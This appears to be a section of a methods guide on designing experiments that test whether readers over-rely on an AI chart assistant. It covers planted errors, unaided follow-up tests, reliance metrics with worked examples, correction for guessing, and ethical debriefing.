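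*VArify* (2026), which describes a tool for checking AI answers about food science, notes that "evidence availability does not ensure scrutiny." The tool combines visual evidence with cognitive forcing. A chart assistant could do the same by asking the reader to compare a claim with an independent figure before copying the claim into a report. It should do this only for claims about trends, causes and calculated results, because a reader who has to confirm every number will probably soon start confirming them without looking.

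## Testing whether readers still reason for themselves

A team can give readers some false claims to see whether they look at the chart before accepting a claim. A later test without the assistant shows what readers can do alone. Two or three people can run both tests with survey software, about 25 charts and 120 readers.

Researchers have not settled on one way to score such tests. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice. Sixteen reported the accuracy of people's final decisions and 13 reported overreliance, but only eight reported underreliance. In nearly all 22, people chose between fixed options. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that measures built for such choices suit LLMs poorly, because a reply can be partly right and can influence people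 gradually over a conversation. Multiple-choice questions about charts avoid some of this difficulty, but the test also needs an open task in which readers write their own conclusions.

### A procedure for a small team

1. Measure each reader's visualisation literacy, and have everyone read three charts without help.
2. Randomly assign readers to no help, an assistant that gives direct answers, or the new design, keeping literacy scores similar across the groups.
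3. Give everyone the same ten charts. In the two AI groups, make the assistant wrong about three of them.
4. Remove the assistant and give everyone six new charts.
5. Give everyone another six new charts a week or more later.
6. Tell readers about the planted errors.

The test needs three groups, given the new design, direct AI answers or no AI, because the new design can leave readers better off than direct answers do but worse off than having no AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) made both comparisons. Participants who received metacognitive feedback, which is feedback on their own thinking, gave fewer problems to an LLM assistant and did better without it afterwards. Rewarding effort had no significant effect on either outcome.

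The 12-question mini-VLAT is the practical choice for measuring visualization literacy. *Testing the Test* points out that the VLAT and CALVI take too much time and effort to fit easily into a larger study. *Adaptive Assessment of Visualization Literacy* (2023) offers shortened versions of both, which choose each question based on the reader's previous answers.

The ten charts should range from easy to hard. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* graded its tasks by how many pieces of information people had to find and combine, and the same rule works for charts. An easy question asks for one value, a medium one asks for a comparison, and a hard one also asks whether the axis exaggerates the difference. A trial run with a few people will reveal any questions that everyone gets right, since those can't be used to measure the benefit of help.

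Each level of difficulty should contain one planted error that resembles those models make, such as matching a colour to the wrong band of the legend. Each wrong answer must also be one of the options, so that the team can count how often people choose it without AI. Rotating the errors among charts of similar difficulty keeps the wrong advice from always falling on the same three charts.

A live model may not make a mistake when the test needs one. Researchers can write the replies in advance or give the model hidden instructions, as Shaw and Nave did, and then read the transcripts to confirm that it gave the wrong answer and kept to it. An assistant that asks questions must at some point state the same false interpretation as one that answers directly. Otherwise it will look safer only because it gave readers nothing false to accept.

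In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, so researchers could see directly who changed their mind. But asking for an answer first is also one of the cognitive forcing designs that reduced overreliance in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. Adding this step would change how people use the direct-answer assistant, so a team that wants to test the assistant as people will use it should compare its users with the no-help group instead.

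### Removing the assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides a good model for the unaided test, but also includes a mistake to avoid. In three experiments with 1,222 people, some participants could use GPT-5 while they worked on fractions or reading comprehension. The researchers then removed it and gave everyone the same final problems. In each experiment, the people who had used the AI solved fewer of these problems than those who had worked alone throughout.

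In the first experiment, the difference was large, at 57% against 74%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, and weak participants in the AI group could reach three by copying from the AI. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the control group lost more of its weakest members. In the second experiment, the researchers based this exclusion on a pretest without AI, and the difference shrank to 71% against 77%. They also made other changes, so the exclusions may not explain all of the shrinkage. It is safest to exclude people only for what they did before the groups began to differ.

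Liu and colleagues also gave the control group a sidebar of material it had already seen, and removed it when the other group lost the AI, so both groups were interrupted. The researchers counted skipped problems too, as a sign of giving up. A chart test can do the same by including a "skip" button that carries no penalty.

They tested people only immediately afterward, as did Yan and colleagues, so neither study shows how long the effects last. A chart team can learn more by adding the delayed test and making half of the new charts a type readers have not seen with the assistant. Some people will not return for the second session, so the team should check whether those who return had similar literacy scores in each group.

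### What to record

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Overreliance rate | Times readers followed wrong advice ÷ all judgements with wrong advice |
| Underreliance rate | Times readers rejected right advice ÷ all judgements with right advice |
| Excess overreliance | Overreliance rate − rate at which the no-help group gives the same wrong answers |
| Insights | Number of different insights per reader, and correct insights ÷ all insights |
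| Chart interactions | Hovers, selections and filters per chart, and the share of AI replies after which the reader returns to the chart |
| Confidence gap | Average stated chance of being right − percentage of answers that were right |
| Unaided score | Score on new charts without the assistant, after correction for guessing |

It is worth calculating the confidence gap separately for the planted errors, where high confidence does the most damage.

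Scoring insights takes judgement. *Read, Critique, or Sketch?* first graded people's critiques of charts against a list of expected points, but abandoned this approach because people could show skill in ways the list did not anticipate. For example, one person might criticise a 3D effect and another defend it, and the quality of their reasons revealed more about their skill than which side they took. Two graders who don't know which group a reader was in can record whether each insight is correct and whether the reader supported it with evidence from the chart. The open task also helps to separate good readers from very good ones, since even people with modest skill often score near the top of multiple-choice tests.

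Papers use the same names for different quantities, so a team should publish its raw counts along with its percentages. Raees and Papangelis define overreliance more narrowly than the table does. They count only cases in which someone changed a correct initial answer because of the AI, and divide by all cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed.

Teams that do record first answers can use two further measures, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out:

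relative AI reliance = changes from a wrong answer to the right one ÷ cases where the reader starts wrong and the AI is right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the reader starts right and the AI is wrong.

Raees and Papangelis's appendix misprints the second formula with an identical numerator and denominator, so the result is always 1. Neither measure covers cases in which the person's first answer already matches the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that such cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI.

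### Forty readers and ten charts

Suppose 40 readers with a direct-answer assistant judge ten charts each, and the assistant is wrong about three. They make 120 judgements with wrong advice and 280 with right advice. They follow the wrong advice 78 times and reject the right advice 28 times:

overreliance rate = 78 / 120 = 65%

underreliance rate = 28 / 280 = 10%.

Some of those 78 readers would have made the same mistake alone. An equal group without AI gives the same wrong answers in 36 of 120 cases, or 30%. The excess linked to the AI is therefore

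65% − 30% = 35 percentage points,

or 42 of the 120 judgements.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, also divide the change by the largest change that was possible. Without AI, 70% of the judgements differed from the wrong advice, so the AI could have changed at most 70%. It changed 35%, which is half of the judgements that would have avoided the error (35 / 70 = 50%). Berger and colleagues calculate this share for each case and then average the results, so the pooled 50% is an approximation.

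The same method works for right advice. If the no-help group answers 70% of those 280 questions correctly and readers with the assistant answer 90% correctly, the gain is 20 points out of a possible 30, or 67%. Readers thus adopted right advice in 67% of the cases where they needed it, and wrong advice in 50% of the cases where they did not need help.

Berger and colleagues use these two rates to separate the ability to tell good advice from bad from a general readiness to accept advice. They borrow two formulas from signal detection theory:

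d′ = z(0.67) − z(0.50) = 0.43 − 0 = 0.43

c = −½ [z(0.67) + z(0.50)] = −0.22.

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero would mean that readers accept right and wrong advice equally often. These readers' d′ is small but positive, so they can tell the two apart only weakly. The negative c means they lean towards accepting advice.

A design can change how readily readers accept AI advice without changing how well they tell right advice from wrong, or the reverse. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and there was no sign that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024)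 likewise separates the losses from relying too much or too little from those caused by failing to distinguish good advice from bad. The remedies differ, since a warning may make readers accept less advice, but only usable evidence will help them judge which advice to accept.

The total score would hide most of this. If everyone who avoids a planted error answers correctly, readers with the assistant get 294 of 400 questions right and those without it get 280. The assistant seems to help a little because readers gain 56 right answers from it and lose 42.

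Now suppose 40 readers with the new design follow wrong advice 54 times out of 120 (45%) and reject right advice 42 times out of 280 (15%). They avoid 24 more errors than the direct-answer group but lose 14 more right answers, a net gain of ten. That gain depends on how often the assistant is wrong, which is 30% of the time here. If it were wrong 5% of the time and readers behaved the same way, they would get wrong advice on 20 of the 400 judgements and right advice on 380. The new design would then avoid 4 errors and lose 19 right answers. At these rates, readers get more right answers with the new design than with direct answers only when the assistant is wrong more than 20% of the time.

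A team should therefore recalculate its results with the error rate it expects in use. The results will still be approximate, because readers who rarely meet an error may become less alert to one. The new design may also be worth using despite its drawbacks if it teaches people to read charts, which the unaided score measures.

### Correcting the unaided score for guessing

Someone who knows nothing will still get about a quarter of four-option questions right. The usual correction, which Yan and colleagues applied to the mini-VLAT, is

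corrected score = right answers − wrong answers / (options − 1).

A reader with 4 right and 2 wrong on four-option questions scores

4 − 2 / (4 − 1) = 3.33.

A person guessing among four options gets on average one right for every three wrong, so the formula subtracts a third of a point for each wrong answer. Pure guessing then scores about zero. A reader who gets 4 right and chooses "I am not sure" for the other 2 still scores 4, so the test should offer that option and explain the scoring.

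The chance of guessing correctly depends on how many options a question has. According to Brockbank and colleagues, the VLAT has 16 true-or-false questions, 3 with three options and 34 with four. Guessing throughout would give an average of 8 + 1 + 8.5 = 17.5 right answers out of 53. The team has to apply the correction for guessing separately to each kind of question and add up the results.

The correction-for-guessing formula assumes that people who don't know the answer choose at random. But misleading charts often draw readers to a particular wrong answer. If a truncated axis misleads a reader, the formula treats the mistake as a sign that some of their right answers were lucky guesses. For misleading charts, the plain percentage of right answers is easier to interpret.

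### How a test can mislead

The industrial study measured intended reliance by asking people whether they would rely on an assistant. This is easier than planting errors, but people's intentions only roughly predict what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance correlated only moderately with how often they followed the AI's advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation.

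A high overreliance rate can look worse than it is if a study has no comparison group working without help. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people with one form of AI assistance adopted its suggestion 61% of the time when the AI was wrong, not far below the 77% when it was right. Yet they answered 24.6% of the questions the AI got wrong correctly, against 19.3% for people without help, a difference that could be due to chance. People who followed the AI's wrong suggestions still failed to notice its errors, but the questions were so hard that most would have been wrong anyway.

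Working faster with AI guidance does not by itself show that readers are disengaged. If they still catch the planted errors and read new charts without help as well as the group that had no guidance, the test shows no loss in their reasoning.

High satisfaction doesn't show that readers understand a chart, either. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the more satisfied group also accepted more errors. Satisfaction ratings help predict whether people will keep using a tool, and the team should report them separately from measures of understanding.

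Small samples cause the most trouble when a team compares readers with high and low literacy. Even the main result of the worked example is less certain than it seems, because each reader makes three judgements and someone who follows one false claim is likely to follow another. If the judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 35-point excess would run from about 23 to 47. With a correlation of 0.3 between a reader's judgements, it widens to about 20 to 50. Brockbank and colleagues handled repeated answers with a mixed-effects logistic regression, which predicts each answer separately and allows each person a different starting level. A chart team could also allow each chart its own level.

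If a team splits the 40 readers into halves by literacy, the less literate half might follow 75% of the wrong advice and the other half 55%. With the same correlation, the interval for this 20-point difference runs from about −1 to 41 points, so the true difference could be zero or very large. Most teams want to know whether the AI adds more errors for one half than for the other, which also requires splitting the no-help group. Measuring that difference as precisely as the overall effect takes about four times as many readers.

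Yan and colleagues calculated that they needed 108 people in three groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, and aimed for 150 to allow for dropouts. That target is sensible for comparing the three groups' average scores, but too small for comparing literacy groups within them.

A nonsignificant result does not prove that an assistant is harmless. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, people who had used an ordinary LLM assistant had 0.80 times the odds of answering an unaided question correctly as people who had worked without one. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 1.51, so the assistant could have cut the odds by more than half or raised them by about half.

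### Planting errors fairly

Planting errors means deliberately misleading people, so someone outside the team should approve the test first. Universities have ethics boards for this, and a company can ask a colleague with no stake in the product. Liu and colleagues planted no errors, but they removed the AI without warning. They obtained approval from a university board and consent from the participants, paid them $15 an hour, and let them withdraw at any time.

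The consent form should state that the assistant can make mistakes and that the team will explain some details of the test later. These statements may make readers more careful than usual, but using the same wording for every group keeps the comparison fair.

Using invented data, such as the exports of an imaginary country, prevents most of the harm, because a false claim about a real vaccine could affect what a reader does later. The errors should also concern particular values and conclusions, not the rules for reading a chart. If the assistant wrongly tells a reader that thicker arrows mean more frequent conversations, the reader may apply that rule to the next network diagram.

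Debriefing readers straight after the first session would be ideal, but learning which claims were false will make them warier in the delayed test and give them an extra lesson. If the data are invented and the stakes are low, it seems reasonable to wait until after the delayed test, as long as the consent form gives the debriefing date. People who do not return should get the explanation by message. If the charts concern readers' health, money or coursework, the team should debrief them the same day and accept a less informative delayed test.

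In a good debriefing, the team shows readers each false claim beside its chart, points out the evidence against it, and explains that it planted the claim. The team should also let readers withdraw their data once they know the study's purpose. In a class, the results should not count towards grades.

### Reading the results together

No single measure shows whether an assistant helps people reason, so the table gives interpretations for combinations of results. "High" and "low" are relative to the no-help group's score where there is one. The suggested changes are starting points for another test.

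| Pattern | Likely meaning | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| High assisted score, low unaided score | The assistant does the reading, and readers miss the practice | Ask for the reader's own interpretation first, and reduce help gradually |
| High assisted score, unaided score equal to the no-help group's | The assistant helps while it is there but teaches nothing | Nothing for looking up facts; add guiding questions for a course |
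| High assisted and unaided scores, little excess overreliance | Readers learn and still check | Keep the design, and try harder and unfamiliar charts |
| High overreliance, low underreliance | Readers accept almost everything | Put independent figures beside claims about trends, causes and totals |
| Low overreliance, high underreliance | Readers distrust right answers too | Remove general warnings and forced delays on simple questions, and show the evidence for right answers |
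| High overreliance and high underreliance | Readers cannot tell right advice from wrong | Simplify the evidence, and teach readers how to use it |
| Few chart interactions, errors caught, steady unaided score | Readers work more efficiently | Nothing |
| Many chart interactions, high overreliance | Readers look at the chart but not at what would expose the error | Direct them to the axis, legend or calculation that matters |
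| High confidence or satisfaction, low unaided score | Readers have a performance illusion | Let them try a chart alone and see their result, and stop choosing designs by ratings |
| High unaided score at once, low after a delay | The gain was temporary | Add short practice sessions on new charts over several weeks |
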